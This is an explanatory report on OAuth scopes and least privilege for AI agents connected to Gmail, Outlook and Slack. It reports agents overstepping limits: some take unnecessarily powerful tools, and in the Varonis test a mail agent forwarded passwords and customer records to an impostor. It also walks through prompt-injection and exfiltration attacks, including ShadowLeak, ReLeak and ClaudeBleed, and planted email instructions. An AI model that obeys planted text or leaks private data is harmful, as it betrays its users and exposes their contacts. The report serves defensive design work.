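Many applications ask for more permission than they need, but the share depends on what counts as excess. *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) judged that 50 of 62 applications from Google's Workspace Marketplace (81%) had more access than their features needed. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) flagged 139 of 1,069 Microsoft 365 applications (13%) because their permissions were unusual for their type. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites an earlier finding that 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web request unnecessary scopes.

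Most of the gap between 81% and 13% comes from how the two studies defined excessive access. Li and her colleagues counted access as excessive even where Google offered nothing narrower. Longo's team compared each application only with others in its category, so they did not count excess that was common within the category.

### Ordinary applications

Li and colleagues installed each of the 62 applications, noted which permissions it requested, and inferred from its description which ones it needed. Two of them labelled the applications separately and then settled their disagreements. They also checked 11 applications by reading source code or watching network traffic, and what they could observe agreed with their labels.

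Two Gmail examples are Uber Travel, which looks for flight bookings so that it can offer a ride on arrival, and WellyBox, which looks for receipts. Both can read all of a user's email. Uber's developers could not have asked for flight bookings alone, because Gmail has no such scope. Limiting Uber's access would require either a narrower scope from Google or something that filters the mail before Uber receives it. Canvas, a learning platform, asks to see, edit, create and delete every file in a student's Google Drive, but it only reads files, so that the student can attach them to assignments. It could presumably manage with a read-only scope, which a strict reviewer could insist on.

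Applications also keep access for longer than they use it. Of the 62, 36 needed data only when the user did something, 19 at scheduled times and 7 only at installation. In a wider set of 218 applications for Google, Slack, Trello and GitHub, only six needed access at moments that depended on other people, such as when a colleague changed code. Li and colleagues therefore propose a program on the user's own phone or computer that fetches the data, filters it and passes on only what the application needs.

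Agents may fit that pattern less well. OpenAI says ChatGPT users can now set up tasks that start whenever a new message reaches their Gmail account. Such a task needs access whenever someone emails the user, which is the rare case the proposal can't handle.

Longo and colleagues found over 8,000 Microsoft 365 applications in Microsoft's marketplace, but could obtain both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. They got these from Microsoft's stores, from applications installed at their own university, and by automatically installing applications in a test organisation. The automatic installation yielded permissions for only 432 applications before they removed duplicates. The 1,069 are therefore not a random sample, and the 13% figure may be wrong for the market as a whole.

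Software then sorted the applications into 24 topics by their descriptions, and three anomaly-detection methods flagged unusual sets of permissions within each topic. An application counted as anomalous only if all three methods flagged it. The results include Officely, a desk-booking application that can delete any chat message in the organisation and remove people from any chat, and monday.com, a project management tool that can change how every employee signs in.

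Longo and colleagues inspected eight flagged applications by hand and report that six had permissions that seemed excessive or hard to justify. Their case descriptions support a lower number, perhaps four. They say one application had too few permissions, one had appropriate permissions, and one had permissions that could be justified. Another, Brochesia, stood out because it used permissions limited to a single team, which is good practice but rare.

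Comparing an application with its peers can also miss permissions it doesn't need. HubSpot and Applauz describe themselves as notification tools but ask to read Teams conversations. The method rated them among the least anomalous because many other notification tools ask for the same thing. It would also overlook an unneeded Mail.Send permission if most applications in a category requested it. Mail.Send isn't among the most unusual permissions the study lists for the eight applications. The one sending permission on that list lets an AI assistant called Vizerto post in chats, and the researchers thought it reasonable.

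### What ChatGPT and Claude request

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar check on AI assistants, comparing the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with the narrowest ones that would support each connector's tools. The table gives the number of API methods each set of permissions allowed.

| Service | ChatGPT, requested | ChatGPT, smallest sufficient | Claude, requested | Claude, smallest sufficient |
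|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 50 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Google file storage | 27 | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| Notion | 32 | 13 | 32 | 29 |
| Dropbox | 44 | 25 | Not compared | Not compared |

Six of the nine connectors had more permission than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only reading, but its permissions also let it change and delete mail. Gmail permissions that allow this also allow sending, so ChatGPT could presumably have sent mail too.

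These figures are a year old, and ChatGPT has since begun to use more of the permissions it holds. OpenAI lists gmail.modify as the scope for its Gmail app. *How to Connect Gmail to ChatGPT* (Timms, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has been able to send Gmail replies since June 2026, one at a time and with the user's approval. By Zhu's measure, adding a sending tool makes the connector less over-privileged, because a previously unused permission now has a use. A connector with no excess permissions by this measure may therefore still have broad access, with a tool for everything its token allows.

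The next table shows how the main connections stood in late 2026.

| Connection | Permission at the service | Can the assistant send? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Gmail | gmail.modify, which includes sending | Yes, replies that the user approves |
| ChatGPT and Outlook | Mail.Send, Mail.ReadWrite and others | Yes, if the organisation's settings allow it |
| ChatGPT and Slack | The scopes that the enabled actions need | Yes, through ChatGPT Agents |
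| Claude and Gmail | Includes sending | Yes, by default after approval |
| Claude and Slack, through Slack's own server | Scopes on the user's token for each tool | Yes |

OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* lists 14 permissions for Outlook mail, including Mail.Send, which covers sending from the user's own mailbox, and Mail.Send.Shared. The only sending the page mentions is plain-text email from shared or delegated mailboxes.

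OpenAI lets users schedule an agent to send its results to a Slack channel. An organisation that doesn't want this can refuse the necessary scope, but OpenAI's *Using Slack in ChatGPT* tells administrators to also disable the actions that depend on that scope.

### Limits in the token and limits in the connector

Suppose a company wants ChatGPT to read Outlook mail but never send it. Its administrator can leave Mail.Send and Mail.Send.Shared out of the request to Microsoft and switch off the actions that need them. Microsoft will then refuse any attempt to send, because the access token doesn't allow it. If the administrator instead approves all the requested permissions and only switches off sending in ChatGPT's settings, the token allows sending, but OpenAI's connector doesn't offer the model a tool for it.

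Employees would notice no difference between these arrangements. But a limit in the connector fails if someone steals the token, if a fault in OpenAI's software exposes the missing tool, or if another administrator turns the setting back on. A limit in the token holds in the first two cases, and in the third it holds until somebody approves a sending permission at Microsoft.

An administrator connecting ChatGPT to Microsoft's services can easily approve more permissions than it needs. OpenAI lets her choose which permissions to request, but Microsoft's confirmation screen only lets her accept or cancel the whole selection. The request can include permissions for actions marked "Upcoming", which ChatGPT can't yet perform. It may also cover Outlook, Teams and SharePoint together. Microsoft grants the permissions to OpenAI's application as a whole, so OpenAI, rather than Microsoft, keeps one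 app in ChatGPT from using permissions meant for another.

Gmail's scopes for creating drafts also allow sending. A company that wants ChatGPT to save drafts but not send them therefore has to rely on OpenAI's switch, or on the approval card that OpenAI may show before an action runs.

An administrator is also more likely to hear about a missing permission than an unnecessary one. OpenAI warns that if she leaves an action on but blocks its scope, users may see errors when they connect or use it. Somebody will probably complain. Nothing visibly goes wrong if she turns an action off but leaves its scope approved, so permissions may well tend to grow.

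Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that common agent frameworks by default treat giving a model a tool as authorisation to use it. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), least privilege can apply to which tools an agent sees, whether the current step needs a tool, what recipient or text goes into the call, how much data comes back, and what a helper agent receives.

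### Computing the smallest set of scopes

If people find it hard to choose a small set of permissions, software might do it for them. Zhu and colleagues built MiniScope, a system that sits between an agent and the services it uses.

1. It takes from each service's documentation a list of the API methods that each scope allows. If one scope allows everything that another does and more, MiniScope treats it as the broader of the two.
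2. The agent submits a plan, which is a list of the API calls it intends to make.
3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it allows.
4. If the agent lacks any of these scopes, MiniScope asks the user, who can allow them once, for the session or always, or refuse.
5. MiniScope checks each call against what the user has granted, and forwards it only if it fits.

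The third step is a standard optimisation problem. Let *x* be 1 for each scope chosen and 0 for the rest. The solver minimises

total cost = Σ cost(scope) × *x*(scope)

on condition that at least one chosen scope allows each planned call. Imagine an agent that needs to read a message and send a reply. Suppose that gmail.readonly allows 32 methods, gmail.send allows one and gmail.modify allows 50. The first two together cost 33, so the solver prefers them to gmail.modify.

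In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a reply to an email about an event. At first, the agent needs only read access. The email contains a planted instruction to delete it after replying, so the agent's revised plan includes a deletion and MiniScope requests much wider access. The user can see that something is wrong and refuse. If the planted text had only changed the reply's recipient, the plan would have needed no extra scope, and Zhu and colleagues say that MiniScope doesn't stop attacks of that kind.

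The MiniScope paper tests its system on artificial requests for ten services, including Gmail, Outlook and Slack. For comparison, it asks language models to name the smallest permissions needed, given the same documentation and plans. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched MiniScope's answer 70–83% of the time, and two open models did so 20–34% of the time. The stronger models' mistakes were mostly requests for too much permission. Current models would probably do better. The comparison also favours MiniScope by design, because it treats the answer from MiniScope's own solver as correct.

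MiniScope added 1–6% to the time a task took. By comparison, asking GPT-5 to choose the permissions for a task across several applications used about 50,000 extra tokens and cost about six cents. MiniScope's confirmation prompts are a bigger burden on users than the delay. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Someone who made ten requests a day would see about two to six prompts. A language model wrote the requests and also played one of the users, so real figures might differ a good deal.

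MiniScope enforces its limit itself, not through the platform's token. It stores the user's real credentials, gives the agent a substitute, and attaches the real ones only to calls that pass its check. This is stronger than leaving a tool off the agent's list, because the agent never holds a credential that the service would accept. But Gmail enforces only the limits of the stored credentials, which may allow more than the user has granted the agent.

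*OAuth Scope Aggregation* (Jia and Peng, 2026), a proposed internet standard, would reduce the number of prompts by having the agent work out the smallest set of scopes for a whole task in advance and ask for them together. The Model Context Protocol instead recommends that an application start with few permissions and ask for more as needed. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) simulated the gradual approach on 23,448 artificial tasks using Google's services. An agent that took the narrowest scope at each step ended up with the smallest overall set at least 98.8% of the time. Asking gradually therefore seems to mean more prompts for the user but hardly any extra permission for the agent, at least with Google's scopes.

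### When there is no smallest set

Sometimes there is no smallest sufficient permission, though the discussion so far assumes there is. For example, an assistant that only needs to list the labels in a Gmail account could use either of two scopes. The gmail.labels scope also lets it edit labels, but reveals nothing about the mail. The gmail.metadata scope doesn't allow any editing, but reveals the sender and subject of every message. Neither scope is smaller, because each allows something the other doesn't. The better choice depends on whether the user cares more about protecting her labels or her privacy.

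Xu measured how often a task has several minimal grants, none contained in another. Xu calls a grant minimal if no other sufficient grant allows only part of what it allows. Xu generated the tasks by grouping related operations from Google's and Microsoft's published tables of which permissions allow which operations. In Microsoft Graph, 29.8%, 30.7% or 33.3% of tasks had several minimal grants, depending on the type of permission. The 33.3% comes from only 24 tasks, but the other two figures each come from more than 400. For tasks built from Google's services, the figure was 3.2%. Xu attributes the difference to Google's finer scopes within each service.

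Permissions that allow the same task can differ greatly in what else they allow. For editing a message in a Teams channel, one minimal grant allows 6 operations and another allows 265. Microsoft assigns nearly every permission a privilege level from 1 to 4, but in the two main permission types, 67.4% and 74.4% of the pairs of such alternatives have the same level. For example, two permissions that let software list and create OAuth grants are both at level 4, although one reaches 11 parts of the API and the other reaches 355.

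These percentages describe the published tables, not how often real agents meet the problem. An assistant that mostly reads and answers mail might never meet it, or might meet it every day. MiniScope would settle a tie by counting methods, which is reasonable but hides a choice from the user. Xu would rather show the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. That could work for the labels example, because most people can say whether they would rather expose their labels or their subject lines. It would work less well for two administrative permissions with long technical names.

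### What agents choose

Xu also gave six frontier models lists of sufficient grants for 285 Microsoft tasks and told them to pick the one that granted the least additional authority. Across 1,708 decisions, they chose a minimal grant 99.0% of the time. In 22.1% of decisions, however, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk and better on at least one. Xu measured the number of operations, how many of them change something, the number of services reached, and whether the grant includes administrative functions.

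Part of the problem is that permission names don't show how much they cover. In a separate test that offered only minimal grants, the models picked the one with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time when they saw only names, and 79.9% of the time when they also saw how many operations each grant allowed. Platforms could easily publish these counts beside their scopes.

Agents do worse when they aren't told to limit their permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites an evaluation with 544 scenarios in which agents could choose between a more and a less powerful tool. Six of the 11 agents took an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases. This is consistent with Xu's 99.0%, because his models chose from a list under an explicit instruction. A model can follow that instruction when given it, yet fail to apply it unprompted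 in the middle of a task.

Benchmarks of this kind also leave out hard cases. According to Xu, ToolPrivBench excludes scenarios in which it is unclear which tool has more privilege, and FORTIS tasks are designed so that one answer always has the least privilege. Even so, human reviewers disagreed with 7 of 200 sampled FORTIS labels, mostly over whether one broad tool or several narrow ones counted as less privilege.

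For connectors like ChatGPT's, the company or an administrator chooses the scopes, and the model can only choose which of the available tools to use. If an agent habitually picks the more powerful tool, that is a reason to give it fewer tools.

Parkinson and colleagues propose using a budget to discourage agents from taking extra permissions. An agent starts with a small set of permissions, and each addition uses up some of its budget. More powerful permissions use more of the budget, and extra permissions expire. A separate system enforces the budget, so it works even if the model ignores how much each permission uses. The agent may never hold some combinations, such as exposure to untrusted text together with access to private data and a way to communicate externally.

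That rule would severely restrict email assistants. An assistant that has read its user's inbox has been exposed to both untrusted text and private data, so it couldn't get permission to send until its session ended and it had lost what it read. It could draft a reply, but a person would have to send it. The proposal is untested, and how well models would respond to the prices remains an open question.

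### Whether people understand the consent screen

Some evidence suggests that people understand consent screens quite well when they look at them. Li and colleagues showed 100 Americans, recruited online, requests from Zoom for Google Calendar, Uber for Gmail and the note-taking application Notability for Google Drive. Of those who saw the ordinary kind of Google request, 97% could say that Zoom would get access to everything in Calendar, 94% that Uber would get access to everything in Gmail, and 91% that Notability would get access to everything in Drive. More than 40% said they would probably refuse. When the request covered only the data the application needed, refusals fell by 56% to 78%.

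Survey participants were paid to answer direct questions about the screen, so their answers can't show how many would read it when they just wanted to get an application working. None of the three requests involved sending messages.

People may respond quite differently to an agent's own prompts. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. By itself, this is weak evidence that people click without reading, because a careful user would also approve nearly all the requests if nearly all were sensible. A better test would mix in some harmful requests and count how many of the harmful ones users caught.

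Even a user who understands the whole consent screen may have no good option. One of Li's participants objected that Uber didn't need all of their emails and suggested sharing a separate folder of travel information instead. Gmail's consent screen doesn't offer that option, so the participant must either let Uber read every email or do without the feature.

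## What can a manipulated or mistaken agent still do within its permissions?

An agent can do serious harm without exceeding its permissions. If it can both read and send mail, a single email from a stranger may make it forward private messages, and the mail service will accept the request because the agent has permission to send. Withholding either permission prevents this, although an agent that can only read may still leak data over the web. Several proposals would limit whom an agent writes to or what it writes, but they work best when the user can specify the recipients and content in advance.

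### One email, three agents

A stranger emails the owner of a small design firm. The message looks like a question about an invoice, but it contains instructions for any AI assistant to find the firm's client list and email it to him. What the owner's agent can do next depends on its permissions.

An agent that can only send can't open the mailbox, so it never sees the email. The stranger would have to reach it another way, perhaps through a web page that the owner asks it to use. If he succeeded, the agent could send a scam to anyone in her name, but it could reveal only what she had told it or what it had found elsewhere. It could also do harm by mistake, with no attacker involved. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes a group of tests in which the user asks for something reasonable, such as emailing a configuration file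 that happens to contain passwords. The scope allows the message.

An agent that can only read may try to obey planted text, but the mail service blocks any attempt to send. The agent can still mislead its user. In another of those tests, hidden text in a document reverses a decision, and the agent's summary reports the reversed decision without mentioning why. An agent might similarly tell the owner that a supplier has changed its bank account, and she might then pay the wrong person herself.

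A manipulated agent that can both read and send email can find a client list and send it to an attacker. The mailbox exposes the agent to text from strangers and holds the private data they want, and the send permission lets the agent pass that data on. The agent could also write to the owner's colleagues from the owner's address, which their agents may trust. In *ClawSafety* (2026), planted requests for data succeeded most often when they came from a team lead or direct manager, while the agents always rejected requests from unknown addresses. An attacker who took over a manager's agent could therefore send requests from the kind of address that other agents trust most.

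Computer scientists call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks permission to do something gets a program that has permission to do it for them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats prompt injection as a case of this, because an agent that follows planted text acts with the user's authority. The mail server receives only a valid token and a request for a permitted action, so it has no way to distinguish what the user wanted from what the person who planted the text wanted.

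### A test with an ordinary request

An attacker may not need to hide instructions in a message. For *Phishing for Lobsters* (updated June 2026), the security company Varonis built a mail agent on OpenClaw, a platform for running one's own agents, and gave it a Gmail inbox full of invented business data. A researcher posing as the team lead, "Dan", wrote from an outside Gmail address and asked for access to a test system during a supposed emergency. The agent searched the mailbox, found passwords and access keys, and forwarded them to him. In response to a second, more casual request, it sent the records of 247 customers.

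The agent failed both of Varonis's tests, whether it had ordinary instructions or strict ones to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests. It did refuse a malicious application's request for access to a Google account, after checking where the consent link led. It was better at spotting suspicious technology than at verifying who was making a request.

These tests show that such failures can happen, but not how often. Varonis sells security products and doesn't report how many times it repeated each test. It used Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since surpassed. The result differs from *ClawSafety*'s finding that agents reject unknown addresses, possibly because the outsider in Varonis's test used a name the agent knew.

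Planted text can also mislead an agent with a false claim instead of an order. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a test in which an email implies that the user has already authorised a reply. The agent's own instructions are to send without asking whenever that seems appropriate, so it has to judge whether the claim is true.

An agent asked only to draft a reply can also be misled into sending it. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security* includes a document stating that the task is complete only once the recipient has the reply, which leads the agent to send it. An Outlook agent without Mail.Send couldn't do this through the API, but a Gmail agent with gmail.compose could.

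### How a read-only agent can leak data

A read-only mail permission limits what an agent can do in the mailbox, but the agent may have other tools. If it can open web pages, it can put private data into the address of a page on an attacker's server, and the server receives the data as soon as the agent requests the page.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* showed in 2025 that an agent can leak a user's email data without being able to send email. The attack targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, a feature that searches many sources and writes a report. ChatGPT could not send Gmail messages at the time, but users could connect their Gmail and allow web browsing. When a user asked for research on her mail, the agent also read an email that Radware had prepared for the attack. It then passed personal details from her inbox to Radware's server without sending an email or showing her any sign of the leak. The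 final version of the attack worked every time in repeated tests. Radware reported the problem on 18 June, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August.

Cato AI Labs, a security research group, reported a similar problem on 3 December 2026, when it disclosed three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the victim didn't have to open the attacker's email. Copilot retrieved it while answering an ordinary request, then leaked data through an image address, a link in a saved file, or code. Microsoft had documented that the environment where Copilot runs code blocks outside connections, but the block failed in this case.

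Microsoft fixed the three flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them. But the same team had exposed a similar flaw a year earlier, and *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the team as saying that "too little progress has been made".

Anyone who wants a read-only agent to keep mail private also has to restrict its web access. Phones had the same problem before AI agents did. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two Android apps that combine their permissions, one reading Gmail credentials and the other sending them over the internet. A single agent with both tools can do both steps itself.

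### Why a send scope can't mean "reply to Anna about Tuesday"

A send scope doesn't limit the recipient or text, so the mail service's permission check allows the agent to reply to Anna about Tuesday, and also to email the client list to a stranger. The user approved the scope when she connected the agent, perhaps months before Anna wrote, so it could not have described this reply. Even a scope that named Anna would not limit the topic. A server can compare two email addresses exactly, but it would have to interpret the text to decide whether a paragraph is "about Tuesday".

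Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation by an agent as any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request. Under that definition, an agent that writes to Ben when the user asked it to write to Anna has exceeded its authority, even if its scope is valid. The definition matches what users want, but Ji and colleagues concede that usually nobody knows the minimum set of actions in advance.

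### Recipient lists and policy rules

The simplest remedy is a list of people the agent may write to. Varonis recommends stopping an agent from starting a conversation with an address it has never corresponded with, or requiring a person to approve the first message. Either rule would probably have kept the passwords from the false Dan, but only if it also covered replies to new addresses, because he had written first.

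A recipient list is much weaker against someone already on it. An attacker who breaks into a client's account can still ask the agent for another client's prices. The list also doesn't restrict content, so an agent could send a confidential file to a listed recipient who shouldn't see it. And if the user knows two people named Anna and both are on the list, the agent could send one Anna's message to the other.

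*Who Grants the Agent Power?* (2025) describes AgentSentry, a system that sets narrower rules for each task. In its example, a user asks an agent to register an account with an app, and the agent opens her email to find the verification code. That email contains a planted instruction to forward her messages. An agent with standing permission to read and send mail follows the instruction. AgentSentry allows the agent only to read mail from the app's domain for a short time, which blocks the forwarding but lets the registration go ahead.

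For the reply to Anna, a similar rule could let the agent read Anna's messages and write only to her. Planted text in one of those messages could then make the agent send data to Anna but nobody else. This would be an improvement, but the published demonstration covers only one scenario on a simulated Android phone. A rule for sign-up is also easy to write because the task involves no sending.

SEAgent, a system built by Ji and colleagues, tracks how information moves between tools. It labels each tool and lets developers write rules about the paths between tools, which can allow an action, block it or ask the user. None of the attacks in their benchmarks succeeded against it, and the agent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected one. However, Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their authority only when hostile input prompts them to, so the results provide little evidence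 about honest mistakes.

Rules of this kind are also hard to apply to email, because blocking every send that follows an outsider's message would stop ordinary replies to customers. Asking the user each time would turn the rule into an approval prompt. Varonis suggests instead that an agent that handles unverified outside email shouldn't have general access to the company's files and customer database. The agent could still reply to outsiders, but it would have less data to leak.

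Rules that check each action separately can miss a leak spread over several harmless-looking messages. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists how to limit such aggregation among the field's main unresolved problems.

### Putting the details in the permission

An OAuth request can already specify more than a scope. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396; Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, May 2023) added a field called "authorization_details". Its main example is a payment of €123.50 to "Merchant A". The application sends the amount and payee with its request, the user sees them when she gives consent, and the bank's servers enforce them.

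A mail service could define something similar for messages. This is an invented example:

```
{
  "type": "send_email",
  "actions": ["send"],
  "recipient": "anna@example.com",
  "subject": "Tuesday",
  "maximum_messages": 1
}
```

If the user approved this, the service could refuse to send anything to the stranger. But the agent could still put anything in the body of the message, including the client list, under the subject "Tuesday". The request could also include the full text, but then the user would have to read and approve the finished message.

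Sharma and colleagues object that, for tasks with several steps, rich requests amount to asking the user to confirm every call. This objection is fair for one-off messages but less convincing for standing limits, because a platform could define a request that covered five named colleagues for a month. Lodderstedt and his co-authors give an example of read access to one directory, and a mail service could presumably treat a folder the same way. That would allow the separate travel folder that a participant in Li's survey suggested.

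The standard (Lodderstedt et al.) leaves each platform to define its own types of request, decide how the consent screen displays them, and build the checks into its servers. A server must reject any type it doesn't recognise. The Gmail, Outlook and Slack permissions described earlier are scopes, so an agent's developer can't use requests like the one above unless the platform adds support for them.

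Even if all three adopted the standard, each might describe a recipient differently. Zehavi (2026), a banking engineer, points out in the draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* that RFC 9396 defines no way for a service to describe its types to applications, which have to learn them through separate arrangements. The draft would let applications look them up automatically. There is also no standard way to tell whether one detailed request covers more than another, so software that tries to choose the smallest permission would need separate logic for each platform.

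### Checking a message against the user's task

Sharma and colleagues propose PAuth, a system in which the user approves a task in plain language and each service itself determines which calls the task requires. Their worked examples are mostly about payments, but the same steps apply to messages. For example, a user might approve the task "Email anna@example.com the start time of my project meeting on Tuesday".

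1. The user reviews the task and signs it digitally, so the agent can't change the wording. Her calendar and mail services each receive a copy.
2. A language model at each service translates the task into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts the part that determines the call to that service. Sharma and colleagues call this a natural-language slice. The mail service's slice is roughly: send to anna@example.com the start time that the calendar returns for Tuesday's project meeting.
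3. The agent asks the calendar for the time. The calendar returns "2 p.m." in a signed envelope, which contains the value, a record of the request that produced it, and the calendar's digital signature.
4. The agent asks the mail service to send "2 p.m." to Anna and attaches the envelope. The mail service checks the signature and compares the recipient and text with its slice. If they match, it sends the message.

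If planted text makes the agent write to the stranger, the recipient no longer matches the slice. If the agent writes "5 p.m." by mistake, the text doesn't match the calendar's signed value. In both cases the mail service stops and asks the user whether she wants to send that message. Unlike a recipient list, PAuth can therefore catch an error in a message to the right person.

"Reply to Anna about Tuesday" is harder, because the agent has to compose the text. PAuth represents anything a language model would make up with a placeholder that no actual value can match, so the mail service would ask the user. Sharma and colleagues describe how to avoid this when an address is missing. The agent first looks up the address, inserts it into the task and highlights it for the user to confirm. An agent could presumably do the same with a drafted reply. The user would then be approving the whole message,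 as with an ordinary approval prompt, but the mail service would let the agent send only the approved text.

### What the PAuth benchmark tested

Sharma and colleagues adapted 95 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of security tests for agents, and added five shopping tasks. Of these 100 tasks, 19 involve Slack and 40 involve office work such as managing a calendar. PAuth accepted all 100 without asking the user anything further. The researchers then made 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for example by changing a recipient, using an unrelated tool or skipping a condition. PAuth blocked all of them, meaning that it would ask the user.

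The 100% acceptance rate applies to tasks with complete instructions. With the original wording, PAuth accepted 71 of the 100 tasks and asked the user about the other 29, which left out details or referred to information stored elsewhere. One original Slack task was to invite a new colleague and add her to "the necessary channels", with details in a message from Bob. The rewritten version gave her name, her email address and the two channels. Most people would write something closer to the original, so 71% is probably a better guide to ordinary use, though even that may be too high for email, where so much of the text is new.

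Together, the 634 blocked calls and the accepted tasks show that PAuth can distinguish a specified call from a different one. The blocked calls alone would show little, since a system that refused everything would also block them. The researchers made the unwanted calls directly instead of trying to trick an agent into making them, which is reasonable because PAuth doesn't trust the agent and applies the same check whatever caused the call.

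The result depends on the user seeing an authentic screen and reviewing every task carefully before signing it. Services must also report their own data truthfully, and their language models must translate each task correctly. GPT-4.1 translated every task in the benchmark correctly, and three other models made no errors on the parts where the researchers tested them. Sharma and colleagues expect translation errors to cause extra prompts far more often than unwanted actions, because PAuth refuses anything that a slice doesn't cover.

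The assumption that users review carefully matters most when the agent is mistaken. If the user knows two people called Anna and the agent inserts the wrong address, PAuth will enforce that address unless the user notices the error. PAuth does make review easier, because the user checks one task instead of a series of calls, and 26 of the benchmark tasks needed at least five calls.

To deploy PAuth, each service would have to run a language model on every task. This cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per service in the tests, so a task with five connected services would cost between $0.01 and $0.19. Services would also have to sign their results and verify each other's signatures, so Gmail would need to verify a result signed by Outlook's calendar. The prototype also sends the text of each task to every connected service, so Slack could see a request that concerned only the user's bank.

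Services can adopt PAuth one at a time, but those that haven't adopted it won't enforce it. For less sensitive services, Sharma and colleagues suggest that an organisation run a trusted intermediary that holds the OAuth tokens, checks each call against the task and passes on only the calls it approves. Gmail and Slack would then need no changes. However, anyone who broke into the intermediary could use the full scopes of every token it held.

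### What ordinary scopes do well

Gmail, Outlook and Slack already check scopes on every API call. This check doesn't need a language model or any knowledge of the user's task, and it works the same way whether the agent is under attack or has made a mistake.

That reliability matters a lot because instructions to a model can fail just when they are needed. Varonis's agent had strict instructions to verify identities but sent the passwords anyway. With a read-only token, it could not have emailed them to Dan, even if his story had completely fooled it. Radware likewise found that OpenAI's restrictions on opening suspicious addresses worked only some of the time. Ji and colleagues add that an attacker can also fool a second model used to detect attacks.

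Scopes are most useful for jobs that need only one of the two permissions. An agent that prepares a morning summary can have read access to mail, but no send permission and no web access. An agent that sends appointment reminders can work from a booking list without opening the inbox. An assistant that answers mail needs to read it and have its replies sent, so a scope can protect the user only if she sends them herself.

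## What happens to these limits when an agent uses the screen instead of the API?

When an agent clicks "send" in a browser where its user is signed in, the service has no permission scope to check, and most other API controls don't apply either. The account's daily sending cap, the spam filter and any rules set by the user's employer still apply. Otherwise, the user depends mainly on safeguards the agent's developer has built in, such as asking her before sending.

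If a user lets an Outlook agent work in her browser, it can send replies even if its API permissions only allow it to draft them. It can open a draft and click the send button, and Microsoft's server accepts this because a signed-in user may send her own drafts.

### Which controls survive

| Control | Through the API | In a logged-in session |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The service refuses requests outside it | None |
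| API rate limit | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Daily sending cap on the account | Applies | Applies |
| Spam detection | Applies | Applies |
| App review | The service may check the application first | The service doesn't check the agent |
| Revocation | The user withdraws the application's access | The user has to end the session |
| Employer's rules for the account | Apply | Apply |

Losing scopes matters most where they were narrow. A TikTok application with only video.upload can't publish, but an agent signed in to the user's account can. A signed-in agent can also use accounts that the official APIs don't cover. WhatsApp has no API for personal accounts, Instagram has none for ordinary ones, and Reddit is closing its public API, but people and their agents can use all three in a browser. A platform that shuts agents out of its API may therefore lead some of them to use its website instead,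 where it has less control over them.

An agent that uses Gmail through the screen is still subject to Gmail's daily cap, but not to the API's per-minute quotas. WhatsApp's opt-in, template and 24-hour rules apply to businesses that use the API, while an agent using a personal account can message anyone whose number it has.

Agents that operate the screen are slow, which in practice limits how many messages they can send. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven agents on booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum on a test website, and each task typically took up to three minutes. At three minutes a message, one agent working without a break would send 480 messages a day. But a single email can have hundreds of recipients, and a user can run several agents at once.

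An agent that uses the screen doesn't go through app review because its developer never requests access from the mail service. Google may have examined a company's Gmail connector in detail, including its security, but that review doesn't cover the company's browser agent. Browser agents also have their own weaknesses. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) describes ClaudeBleed, a flaw in Anthropic's Chrome extension that was first reported in May. Another extension could pose as Claude's website and direct Claude to read the user's Gmail or send email in her name. Gmail would presumably have recorded only ordinary activity from her browser.

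Revoking an agent's access becomes easier to get wrong. Suppose a user has connected ChatGPT to Gmail through the API and has also signed in to Gmail in ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers. If she removes ChatGPT from the connected applications in her Google account, its token stops working, but the browser session is a separate login. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* tells her to end that session by clearing the site's cookies in ChatGPT's settings. If the agent instead works through an extension in her own browser, it shares her session, so she has to restrict or remove the extension to cut off the agent without signing herself out of Gmail.

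An employer's rules still apply when an agent uses the screen, because they are attached to the account. An employee's agent can't post in Slack channels that are read-only for that employee. An Exchange Online moderation rule holds the agent's messages until a person approves them, which probably makes it the strongest of the remaining controls.

### Whose browser the agent uses

A browser agent can use its own browser or share the user's. The cloud browser keeps its own cookies and doesn't use accounts already open on the user's device. The browser inside ChatGPT's desktop app also keeps its own logins, but OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* directs users to a Chrome extension when a task needs their existing sessions. Claude in Chrome is also an extension.

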